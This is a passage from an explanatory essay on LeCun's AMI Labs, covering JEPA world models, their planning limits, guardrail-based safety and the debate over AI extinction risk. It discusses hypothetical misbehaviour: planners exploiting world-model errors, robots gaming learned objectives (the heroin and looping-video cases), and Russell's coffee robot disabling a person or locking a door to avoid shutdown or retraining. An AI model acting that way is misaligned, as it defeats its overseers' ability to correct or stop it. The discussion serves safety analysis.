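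People also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system moved from one goal to the next on a fixed schedule. They had also tried camera positions by hand until one worked. A robot that needs pictures of each stage of a job can't plan how to clear a table, so the experiment is far from the general planning LeCun wants.

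Assran and colleagues name two obstacles to longer plans. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and errors accumulate when the model feeds its predictions back in. LeCun himself criticizes LLMs for the second problem. Having the robot observe the world again after each action helps correct these errors, just as a proof-checker helps an LLM, but those observations come too late to correct a forecast the robot needs before it moves.

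V-JEPA 2 also became less accurate the further ahead it had to predict people's actions. In a test on cooking videos, it had to predict what the cook would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for the best earlier model. The team also connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, which fits LeBrun's view that world models and LLMs complement each other.

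### How far ahead the models can plan

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (September 2026) tested how far ahead such models, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, can usefully plan. The models gave useful guidance only when the target was close to the end of the predicted sequence. Even when a real simulator replaced the learned predictor and forecast five steps perfectly, planning failed if the target was further away than that.

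The planning formula suggests why. If the goal is 20 steps away and the system looks five steps ahead, it picks the five steps that end nearest to the goal. That could take a robot to the wrong side of a wall when it should have started by moving away from the goal to reach a door. Solving this problem requires a longer search, intermediate goals or a better measure of progress, not a more accurate world model.

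Planning has improved somewhat since V-JEPA 2. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), posted on October 8, trains a single model to propose actions and predict their results, so the search can start from plausible movements instead of random ones. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on tasks requiring long plans. It also planned 32 times faster. These are large gains within one year, though the system still failed more than half of the long tasks.

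### What the May 2026 preprints found

In late May 2026 LeCun and his university colleagues posted two papers that Tech Times described as the sharpest technical test of AMI's bet so far. Neither paper lists AMI as an affiliation. LeCun appears on both under New York University and Balestriero under Brown, and the other co-authors came from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the Montreal institute Mila and elsewhere.

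*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) examines whether a representation matches the real state of the world. For a robot arm with two joints, the real state is a pair of angles, and the camera image depends on them in a complicated way. Ideally the network would recover the two angles from the images. Klindt and colleagues prove that LeJEPA recovers such hidden variables, up to a rotation or reflection, if the variables are independent, follow a Gaussian distribution, and change over time by a simple random process.

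The proof depends on how strongly a feature's value correlates with its value a moment later. Suppose this correlation is 0.9 for some variable. It is also 0.9 for a feature proportional to that variable, but only 0.81 (0.9²) for one based on its square and about 0.73 for one based on its cube. LeJEPA is trained to produce representations that change little between related inputs, so any distortion of the true variable makes the loss worse. The team checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard background results as given. They also proved that if the representation is right, plans made with it are as good as plans made with the true variables, provided that the cost function doesn't change when the representation is rotated.

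The same paper proves that, among worlds that meet its other assumptions, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. The team tested how much this matters on a simulated two-jointed arm. When they drew the arm's positions at random from a Gaussian, LeJEPA recovered up to 95 percent of the variation in the joint angles. When the training data came from a controller moving the arm toward goals, LeJEPA never recovered more than 50 percent. Those movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so the non-Gaussian data may not be the only cause.

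Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through something close to random exploration, which could be a problem for AMI's industrial plans. Records from a power plant come from operators and automatic controllers that keep it near chosen settings, and no operator would vary those settings at random to give a model better data. The team suggests that information about actions might make the Gaussian condition unnecessary, but has not proved it. The theorem also covers only the encoder, so the system would still have to learn what each action does.

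Maes and colleagues built a shared set of simulated tasks in which researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the background color, the lighting, the size of an object, or the friction of a surface. Most existing tests resemble the training data so closely that a model can pass them by using accidental patterns. On the new tests, current world models were brittle, even under mild visual changes. A person who can push a block across a white table can also push it across a gray one, so a model that fails after such a change has not learned the rules of pushing in a form it can reuse. This kind of failure is a problem for JEPA, which is supposed to drop irrelevant details, although the platform also covers rival designs. Results from these simulations provide little evidence about how a much larger model would perform in a factory.

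### A small text model against a large LLM

LeCun and Balestriero's October 29 paper is partly AMI's own work, because both list the company beside their universities. It concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. They argue that the choice of training pairs matters more than size. The paper does not involve robots or planning.

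Researchers trained a text JEPA on different descriptions of the same image. The descriptions share a scene but not their wording, so training encourages the network to represent the scene and discard the wording. An LLM learns from the beginning of a text and its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. In a smaller experiment with photo captions, the researchers estimated that the scene accounted for about 80 percent of the main part of the JEPA's representation, compared with 61 percent for a network that predicted the next word.

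The main test used a set of image–caption pairs. For each pair, it compared the image's ten nearest neighbors according to DINOv2, an image model, with the caption's ten nearest neighbors according to the text model. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, or about 1.8 shared neighbors out of ten, while Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger, scored 0.154, or about 1.5. Both are far above chance, which is about 0.1 out of ten, but neither is close to full overlap.

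The small model also had unusual training data. *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, points out that a captioning system called LLaVA wrote most of the text, using another vision model to process the images. LLaVA runs on an LLM, so the JEPA was learning from text that an image model and an LLM had already helped produce. The JEPA's researchers acknowledge that the comparison depends on this text. The forum summary adds that they set the weight of SIGReg after seeing results on this benchmark, which may have raised the score slightly.

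In a fairer comparison from the same paper, two networks of the same size trained on the same texts. The one that predicted the next word scored 0.111 after 900 million training samples, while the JEPA scored 0.109 after 21.6 million, about 42 times fewer. The training method clearly made the difference here. In the smaller experiment, training the next-word network on pairs of captions barely helped it, so the JEPA's advantage doesn't come just from knowing which captions belong together.

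The test measures only how closely the similarities a text model computes match those an image model computes. An LLM can do badly on it and still write software or prove theorems, so the test can't support Cadot's headline, which suggested that LeCun might have proof that an LLM's size does not determine its quality. The text JEPA produces lists of numbers and can't write a sentence, so the image-captioning demonstration used a language model to write the captions.

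The paper also includes a theorem that JEPAs trained separately on text and images will learn the same representation up to a rotation. It assumes, among other things, that each type of input determines the scene completely and that the training problem has only one solution up to rotation. Li (2026) replies in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that these assumptions conflict when both items in every training pair show the same scene. Training on such pairs makes the representations of two descriptions of a dog match, but does not determine whether they should be closer to a cat's or a truck's. Many arrangements therefore minimize the loss equally well, and the text and image models could learn different ones. In Li's example, with 60 scenes and representations of eight numbers, the set of best solutions has 436 dimensions, and rotations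 account for only 28 of them.

The theorem can avoid this problem if the training pairs also link different but related scenes, but the paper doesn't show that its experiments meet the conditions. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that better training pairs produce better agreement. Balestriero and LeCun note that real captions describe only part of an image, and that they have not proved uniqueness for the LeJEPA loss they used. Their analysis also leaves out models that predict the results of actions, the kind AMI needs for robots and factories.

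## The claim that AMI's systems will be controllable and safe

Developers make an LLM safe mainly by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples and ratings of good replies. This makes bad replies less likely, but the model can still produce them, and an unusual prompt may bring them out. Writing such prompts on purpose is called jailbreaking. LeCun thinks that no amount of fine-tuning will solve this problem, but that a system that plans can avoid it.

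LeCun made the case in *World Models* (2026), a talk at ETH Zurich in June. A planner can have a task objective, which measures how close a plan comes to finishing the job, and guardrail objectives, which measure whether carrying out the plan would hurt anyone. It searches for actions that satisfy both, so LeCun considers it "intrinsically safe". "You can't jailbreak a system like this," he said, because it can do nothing except optimize its objectives. This approach, which he calls objective-driven AI, is the basis for the "safety guardrails" that AMI Labs promises.

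One advantage of the idea is that the planner applies a guardrail every time it chooses an action, even in situations nobody thought of during training. Engineers can also read, test and tighten the guardrail without retraining the whole system. LeCun's comparison with LLMs is a little unfair, since their developers also surround them with separate programs that screen requests and replies. A bigger problem is that the planner still depends on trained networks to recognize the current situation and predict the next one, and those networks can also fail on unusual inputs.

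### The modules of the 2022 design

The design comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper LeCun wrote while he was at Meta. He still presents it as the long-term vision in his slides for an April lecture at Brown, also titled *World Models* (2026).

A perception module turns sensor data into a representation of the current state. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module assigns each state a cost, with higher costs for worse states. The actor then revises its proposal to reduce the total cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

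The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Engineers write the intrinsic cost (IC), and training never changes it. It measures how bad a state is right now. For a robot, LeCun suggests costs for excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints.

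TC is the trainable cost, or critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It trains on past states from memory, each paired with the intrinsic cost that followed some time later. With a good critic, the planner doesn't have to simulate the distant future. If a robot's battery is draining far from a charger, the critic can assign a high cost long before the battery is empty.

Each part is a weighted sum of simpler costs. For the intrinsic cost:

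IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s)

The configurator sets the weights, u₁ to u_k, so that the system can focus on different things at different times. But LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If training could alter that cost, a robot might reduce it by redefining pain instead of avoiding damage.

### Planning with a guardrail

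An unconstrained planner looks only for the actions that best accomplish its task. With guardrails, the problem becomes:

choose a₁, …, a_T to minimize Task(s₁, …, s_T)
subject to G_i(s_t) ≤ L_i for every guardrail i and every step t,
where s_t = P(s_{t−1}, a_t)

The actions are a₁ to a_T, and P is the world model. G_i is the cost that guardrail i assigns to a state, and L_i is the highest cost allowed under that guardrail. In his slides, LeCun attaches guardrail costs to every predicted state, not just the last, so a plan that knocks over a glass on the way to its goal can fail the check.

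Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup across a table while a person sits nearby. The guardrail requires it to stay at least 30 centimeters from the person, and the task cost is the time the movement takes. The planner compares three paths:

| Path | Task cost | Closest predicted distance | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 seconds | 12 cm | No |
| B | 6 seconds | 35 cm | Yes |
| C | 9 seconds | 80 cm | Yes |

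The guardrail rules out path A, which the arm would otherwise take, so the arm takes path B, the faster of the two that remain. In the notation above, G is 30 minus the distance in centimeters, and L is zero.

The 2022 paper adds the costs together instead of using hard limits of this kind, so a lower task cost can outweigh a guardrail's penalty. If every centimeter inside the limit adds 0.1 to the cost, path A costs 4 + (18 × 0.1) = 5.8, which is less than path B's 6, so the arm passes 12 centimeters from the person. If every centimeter adds 1, path A costs 22 and the arm takes path B. In recent slides, LeCun describes guardrails as implementing "safety constraints", which suggests hard limits, but his diagrams still label them as costs.

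Even a hard limit applies only to predicted distances. If the world model overestimates the distance on path B by 8 centimeters, the arm will pass 27 centimeters from the person and violate the guardrail, even though the predicted distance satisfied it.

Searching more paths makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose the planner also considers some five-second paths that would actually pass 20 centimeters from the person, and that the model's errors on these paths are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. Each path gets through the check only if the model overestimates its distance by at least 10 centimeters, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 21 percent with ten such paths and 90 percent with 100. If any get through, the planner will choose one of them, because they are all faster than path B.

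Similar paths tend to have similar errors, so the risk may grow more slowly than this. But planners commonly draw new candidate paths close to the best earlier ones, which can lead them directly to a mistake in the model.

Engineers usually deal with prediction error by adding a safety margin. If the arm had to keep a predicted distance of 45 centimeters, the model would have to be wrong by five standard deviations to let a 20-centimeter path through, which happens about three times in ten million. But the wider limit also rules out path B, so the arm has to take nine seconds. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) similarly noted that a system could plan for the worst case instead of the average one. To do so, it needs a realistic estimate of how bad the worst case is.

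### What a guardrail has to recognize

Guardrails are easy to write for a minimum distance from a person or a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor, and engineers have long put limits like the latter into industrial controllers. Many of AMI's intended customers need limits of this sort. But at ETH, LeCun described guardrails that would also stop a system from having "any kind of deleterious effect", and nobody knows how to write that as a formula. For example, a household robot can stay within every limit on speed, force and distance and still hand a toddler a bottle of pills.

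Some researchers specify the danger with an example instead of a formula. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of a failure, and a safety filter steers the robot away from similar states. The user can change the image and adjust how cautious the filter is while the system is running. But the method assumes the image was in the world model's training data, so it doesn't cover accidents missing from that data.

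A guardrail also has to recognize the forbidden state from the world model's representation. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that controllers can act unsafely when the representation lacks the information a constraint needs. For example, a hot stove can look the same as a cold one to an ordinary camera. A guardrail against touching hot surfaces is then useless without a heat sensor, however strict its limit. JEPA makes this problem more pressing because it drops unpredictable details, and some of them, such as which way a child will run, can matter for safety.

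Planning over long periods complicates this further. LeCun wants the system to plan a trip from New York to Paris in broad steps first, such as getting to the airport, and to fill in the details later. His slides put guardrails at both levels. A broad step like "take a taxi" contains no distances between objects, so the system can check those distances only after it has settled on the overall plan. If every detailed version breaks a guardrail, the system has to change the overall plan. LeCun told the ETH audience that planning at several levels is an unsolved problem.

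### Tests of safety constraints in learned world models

The search problem in the robot-arm example also affects real systems. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner often proposes action sequences unlike those in the training data. These lead to states the world model has rarely or never encountered, where its predictions can be badly wrong. The paper proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model on them as well.

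LeCun prefers world models that allow gradient-based planning, in which the system calculates how a small change to each action would alter the cost. This is efficient, but researchers use the same technique to create adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often two planning methods that sample candidates instead of following gradients produce such inputs by accident. Between 7 and 52 percent of the final plans were adversarial, depending on the setup. Restricting the actions to an allowed range lowered these rates to between 1 and 37 percent, and the world models could not detect the adversarial plans.

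The most informative test of guardrails is in *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, November 2026). The team used LeWorldModel, a JEPA that LeCun and Balestriero helped create, to park simulated vehicles from overhead images. The researchers came from the University of Michigan, the University of Illinois and Toyota, whose venture arm has invested in AMI. They ran 96 parking tasks in each of three settings: a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic copy of a real parking lot. A run counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, with the trailer, jackknifed.

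One method they tested closely resembled LeCun's guardrail costs. A trained network predicted the vehicle's clearance from obstacles in each imagined future, and the planner added a large penalty whenever the clearance fell below zero. It still produced unsafe runs in 36.5 percent of the car tasks, 41.7 percent of the trailer tasks and 12.5 percent of the photorealistic ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in both the imagined futures and the clearance network, and point out that a finite penalty can't guarantee safety.

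Their own method had no unsafe runs in 288 tasks. It uses additional networks to convert the world model's predictions into physical positions and to mark obstacles in the current image. It then adds a safety margin calculated from measured errors. The team compared predicted and actual movements on 1,000 drives held out of training and recorded the largest scaled error on each. They set the margin at the 951st smallest of these errors, so that at least 95 percent of similar drives should stay within it. The planner also keeps only the parts of a plan from which the vehicle could still stop safely. If the next action fails this check, the planner uses the last safe stopping plan.

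The vehicles could still park with the margin in place. The full method completed 82.3 percent of the trailer tasks, compared with 72.9 percent without the margin and 60.4 percent without the whole shield. Without the shield, 34.4 percent of the trailer runs were unsafe. This is strong evidence for LeCun's general idea that a planner should check its actions against explicit limits. It also shows that a guardrail needs a lot of engineering before it works.

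The guarantee is weaker than the perfect record suggests. With no failures in 288 tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, or ten accidents a day at a depot that parks 1,000 vehicles daily. The 95 percent figure also applies only to drives that resemble the 1,000 used to set the margin. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold simultaneously for all the candidate plans a planner examines, so a search could still favor a plan with an unusually large error. It also does not cover mistakes in the obstacle map.

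Other groups are combining the same methods in different ways. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) limits the number of plans that the world model ranks at each step, which should reduce the chance that a plan ranks first because of a prediction error, and adds a separate safety shield. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) estimates the errors in both the predicted states and the constraint, then carries that uncertainty through the plan. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) corrects only the plans that look hazardous.

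AMI does not appear to have published its own test of guardrails. LeCun's April slides include guardrails in diagrams of how AMI's systems should plan, but in the robot experiments the slides present, such as those with V-JEPA 2, the system plans toward a goal without any guardrails. For now, the evidence that guardrails can work in a JEPA comes from outside the company.

### Who can change the objectives

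LeCun's claim that nobody can jailbreak such a system assumes that the guardrails stay in force. In the 2022 design, the intrinsic costs are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights. If it reduced the weight on the robot arm's distance cost from 1 to 0.1, the arm would switch from path B to path A. LeCun warned that if the configurator could adjust these costs in complicated ways, engineers might lose control of the system's basic drives, including its guardrails. He suggested adjusting only the weights in a simple sum, but that doesn't prevent a weight from falling too low. The obvious solution is to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrails or their weights at all, but the paper doesn't require this.

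The system can also act without checking its actions against its guardrails. Planning is slow, so the 2022 paper describes a faster mode in which a network trained to imitate the planner's choices goes straight from the current state to an action. LeCun states that this mode uses neither the world model nor the cost. The guardrails influenced the examples the network learned from, but nothing checks its actions in new situations. This is the same weakness he sees in fine-tuned LLMs. Engineers could add a check to the fast mode, but this would make it somewhat slower.

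People can change the objectives too. Someone who can only give the system tasks may be unable to get past a fixed guardrail, which would be an improvement on LLMs. But whoever runs the software can rewrite or delete the guardrail, which is easier when it is separate from the world model. This flexibility would help someone use the model to build a weapon as well as help a careful factory owner.

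### Byrnes's critique and the replies

The most detailed criticism of LeCun's cost module came in 2023 from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works full-time on what motives to build into brain-like AI. Byrnes accepted that LeCun's design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone worked out what code to put in the intrinsic cost, a hard technical problem that LeCun's paper covers in a few sentence fragments.

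Byrnes began with pain, hunger and curiosity, which LeCun's paper mentions. He argued that each could make a machine harder to control by giving it a reason to resist being switched off or to gather resources. Removing these drives would not be enough, he argued, because a system may need curiosity to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell can have the same effect. He also rejected the suggestion that people could simply treat such machines well, because a person without a conscience also feels pain and hunger but may repay kindness only while it is useful.

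Byrnes then turned to the drives that are supposed to make the machine kind. LeCun suggests a cost that falls when a robot perceives joy in the people around it, but doesn't explain how to build one. Byrnes guessed that people would label video from the robot's cameras by how happy everyone looked, a network would learn to predict the labels, and engineers would freeze that network and install it in the intrinsic cost. A robot could then score very well by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. Byrnes was not predicting this particular outcome, but giving one of countless strange examples of how a robot could score well while producing a bad result.

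The frozen network must correctly evaluate situations unlike any that people labeled, and the critic must correctly evaluate plans unlike any the system has tried. A search for low-cost plans also favors plans whose cost either network mistakenly underestimates. Byrnes imagined a system that edits videos of happy people and discovers that certain odd textures produce an excellent score. It plays them in a loop, then notices that people might want to turn the video off.

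This is the robot-arm problem again, but a safety margin helps much less. Engineers can measure the error in a predicted distance, but not in predicted joy in situations nobody has labeled, because there is no agreed right answer to compare with. Byrnes saw some promise in penalizing plans that seem too unfamiliar, but the obvious versions would also stop the system from learning new things or doing research.

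In the discussion that followed, he raised the further problem that if the intrinsic cost takes the world model's representation as input, and the world model keeps learning, then a fixed cost has a changing input. The work on LeJEPA shows that even under ideal conditions, its training determines the representation only up to a rotation or reflection. Two equally good networks can therefore store the same position as different numbers, and a guardrail written for one might not work correctly on the other.

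Byrnes concluded that this should be settled first. He wrote that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species but had only a few vague sentences on how to make it care about people, everyone would want the rest of the project to stop until that question was answered.

Roman Leventov, another writer on AI alignment, replied that a modified version of the design might work. He proposed an "altruism controller" that would track how much each plan was driven by concern for people and how much by the machine's own needs. The controller would treat it as normal for power-saving to dominate when a robot plans an arm movement, and for concern for people to dominate when it plans a whole day. If a plan departed from the usual pattern, the system would stop and reconsider. Leventov also thought some tension between the two motives could be useful, since a completely obedient robot would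 be dangerous in the wrong hands.

For situations outside the training data, he suggested adding networks to the critic that evaluate whether a plan's ethics, science and reasoning are sound. To handle the problem of changing representations, he proposed letting the world model learn slowly enough for the other modules, and the people overseeing them, to keep up. He admitted that the altruism controller could fail, that a machine able to tamper with itself could defeat it, and that the whole program would require an enormous amount of new science. He said the methods used to align LLMs are not provably safe either.

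Byrnes answered that he still had no idea what code to write, even if only one person's opinion of good ethics and good science counted. Leventov's controller has the same difficulty, since it needs a reliable way to tell which parts of a plan come from concern for people, and that is close to the problem it was meant to solve.

LeCun answers that engineers will refine the guardrails as they go. Digital Watch reports that he expects future systems to have built-in guardrails and compares the process to aviation, where engineering and regulation made airplanes safe. This is a reasonable answer for the products AMI describes. A factory can test a controller in simulation, start with wide safety margins and investigate every accident, and *JEPA-Shield* is an example of that kind of progress. Byrnes's heroin case is of little relevance to a system that keeps a reactor below a certain pressure.

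The comparison is weaker for the "universally intelligent systems" that AMI also promises. Aircraft engineers agree on what a crash is, and a faulty wing does not search for ways to pass inspection. But a planner optimizing a flawed objective can find actions that score well on every measure its designers specified. Refining the guardrails then depends on people noticing the flaw and still being able to correct the system.

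## LeCun's arguments against extinction risk, and the replies

LeCun expects machines to become as capable as people, but he disputes that this would be dangerous. In a conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, which the two published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match humans in every domain. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that machines would eventually surpass people in all domains, perhaps within the lifetimes of some of his listeners but possibly not within his own.

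LeCun expects people to stay in charge. In dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), a transcript of the Delhi session, he compares future AI systems to a politician's staff or a professor's students, who are often smarter than the person they work for. "We will still be their boss," he told Manyika. This is reassuring only if the machines obey. Salaries, reputations and the law give human staff reasons to obey, but nobody yet knows what would make a machine obey a manager less intelligent than itself.

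LeCun has dismissed the existential threat from AI for years. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quoted him as calling it "preposterously ridiculous". On October 12, 2026, he said in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He accepts other dangers. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that people would almost certainly turn AI into a weapon and that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III under human command. Such a war could ruin humanity's prospects whoever gave the orders, so his denial is narrower than it sounds. He rejects the idea that people could lose control of the machines by accident.

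### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun argue that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together in the evolution of our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Natural selection gave animals the goal of surviving, but a machine that never went through natural selection need not have that goal. They add that not all intelligent animals seek power. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

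According to *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, this reasoning implies that people might have reason to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not one they built themselves. The argument works well against the movie plot in which a computer becomes conscious and turns on its makers, but less well against bad habits that a machine learns in training. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If refusing to give up on a task scores well, developers will get a machine that refuses to give up, even though it never evolved under pressure to survive.

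Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a different objection when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. The exchange survives in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, nothing else has any value, and p is the chance that the person switches the robot off before it gets the coffee:

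leave the person alone: expected reward = 1 − p
press the button: expected reward = 1

Pressing the button is better for any p above zero, even one in a million, so the robot needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to choose it. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because those help with almost any goal.

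LeCun answered that this could matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but that nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

LeCun is right that one simple term fixes Russell's coffee example. If engineers subtract a penalty, h, for harming a person, pressing the button earns 1 − h, which beats 1 − p only if h is smaller than p. Since p can't be more than 1, a penalty of 2 always rules out pressing the button.

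But suppose the robot can also lock a door so that the person can't reach the switch. This hurts nobody, so it incurs no penalty, and the robot again earns the full reward by making sure it stays on. The engineers need another term for the door, and more for every other way of protecting the switch. Zador suggested in the debate that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. He meant this as a point against Russell, who replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

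The same arithmetic gives some support to another of LeCun's claims, that intermediate goals drive behavior much more weakly than built-in ones. The robot gains only p by protecting itself. If people rarely switch it off, p is small, and even a mild penalty outweighs the gain, as long as the penalty applies to what the robot does to protect itself.

LeCun listed other protections, including that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of errands, but a controller that keeps a chemical plant running never finishes its task, so it always has future reward to lose if it is shut down. How much it would lose depends on how far ahead it looks, and the critic in LeCun's own design is meant to make it look further ahead.

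LeCun also said that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person. He argued that a second machine with similar computing power, built only to neutralize the first, would win because specialists beat generalists. Russell called a similar proposal from Zador "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, took the idea to mean that the defending machines would be armed and could have faulty objectives of their own. LeCun compared the defenders to a police force with authority only over machines.

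His most important protection is that people can change a machine's objectives. He suggested everyone could agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update them and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He expected this to be far easier with machines than with people, since engineers can modify a machine's firmware. But Russell's arithmetic applies to rewriting a machine as well as to switching it off. Turning the coffee robot into a tea robot would reduce the expected amount of coffee, so the robot has the same reason to lock the door.

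LeCun and Russell both used Facebook as evidence, and they agreed that it had corrected its objective only after using the wrong one on the public. LeCun, who worked there, said the company had stopped maximizing clicks and had later stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as the ordinary process of correcting an objective once its side effects emerged. Russell said it proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

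LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody set up fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, he said, but they pursued a fixed objective, profit, and outwitted the people who tried to stop them. LeCun had already conceded that societies sometimes fail to control corporations and governments, and had called this a much more immediate existential threat than AI. Whether or not climate change threatens human survival, the example shows that people can know an objective is causing great harm and still fail to change it.

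Bengio suspected that the two sides differed partly in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Bengio's figure was only an illustration, and LeCun gave none of his own. But not being worried "at all" is justified only if the chance of failure is far below 0.1 percent.

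Russell was right that a machine can resist control without having a drive to dominate. His example does not show that a machine with well-designed limits would resist, and LeCun was right to insist on that difference. Their disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can write limits that hold, which is also the open question about AMI's guardrails.

### Whether it is too early to worry

LeCun ended one of his replies to Bengio by saying that until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous machines with real intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". He told Manyika that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" to reach the kind of intelligence AMI is looking for. According to Capacity's report on his interview with the news site Axios, he pointed to a long history of AI researchers being too optimistic about when machines would overtake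 people. In Delhi he said that whenever scientists discovered a new approach, somebody predicted that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident short forecasts. It is a weaker reason for a confident long one, as Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. For the sake of argument, Alexander grants that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence and asks how long the next big idea would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. One common version puts the chance that something which has lasted t years will last at least r more at:

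t / (t + r)

The design behind LLMs dates from 2017, so by 2026 it had gone nine years without an equally revolutionary successor. The formula gives an even chance of a successor within another nine years and a 25 percent chance within a third of that time, or three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the formula gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five. So even someone who expects human-level AI to need an idea as big as deep learning should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive around 2030.

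Alexander considers two reasons the wait might be longer. The easiest ideas may already have been found, but in the past the number of researchers has grown enough to offset this. A new idea also takes time to become useful. It took five years to get from the 2017 design to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large data centers now exist. He also thinks the leading labs will continue with LLMs as long as scaling works, then try the alternatives they already know about.

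Alexander's estimate is rough, since it uses a single waiting time and depends on which past ideas count as revolutionary. LeCun also says that several breakthroughs are needed. If three are needed, and each has an independent 25 percent chance of arriving within five years, the chance of getting all three by then is about 1.6 percent. But the breakthroughs are probably not independent, because the same surge of money and researchers makes all of them more likely, and LeCun believes he already has one of them, JEPA. The calculation shows that needing a new method doesn't guarantee plenty of time, though it doesn't show that the new systems would be dangerous.

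LeCun's own forecasts support the point more strongly. Digital Watch reports that he is optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through something other than today's LLMs. In March 2026 he hoped AMI would have "fairly universal intelligent systems" within three to five years. He has been more cautious elsewhere, as in Delhi, and a fairly universal system could still fall short of human-level ability. But if AMI's schedule is even roughly right, it is not too early to ask how to control what the company is building.

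The condition LeCun set in 2019 has also changed. He could say then that nobody had the beginnings of a design, but he published one in 2022, and investors have since put more than a billion dollars into pursuing it.

LeCun also argues that human-level AI will arrive gradually. In Delhi he said that it is "not going to be an event", because there is no single secret to discover and machines will overtake people at one task after another. In Seoul he said that gradual progress across many fields makes it impossible for an AI with superhuman powers to appear suddenly and rule humanity.

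Steven Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's cost module, thinks a new method could arrive much more suddenly than LLMs did. He argued in 2025 that the human cortex runs roughly one general learning algorithm, which is simple enough for the genome to specify and lets people learn everything from farming to rocket science. LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human writing, so they became useful and attracted attention long before they could replace people. A machine with a brain-like algorithm might do little of interest until researchers worked out its last parts, and then learn most things by itself. Byrnes guesses that a gaming computer might be powerful enough to run it and even train it. If so, a small group could build one before most people noticed.

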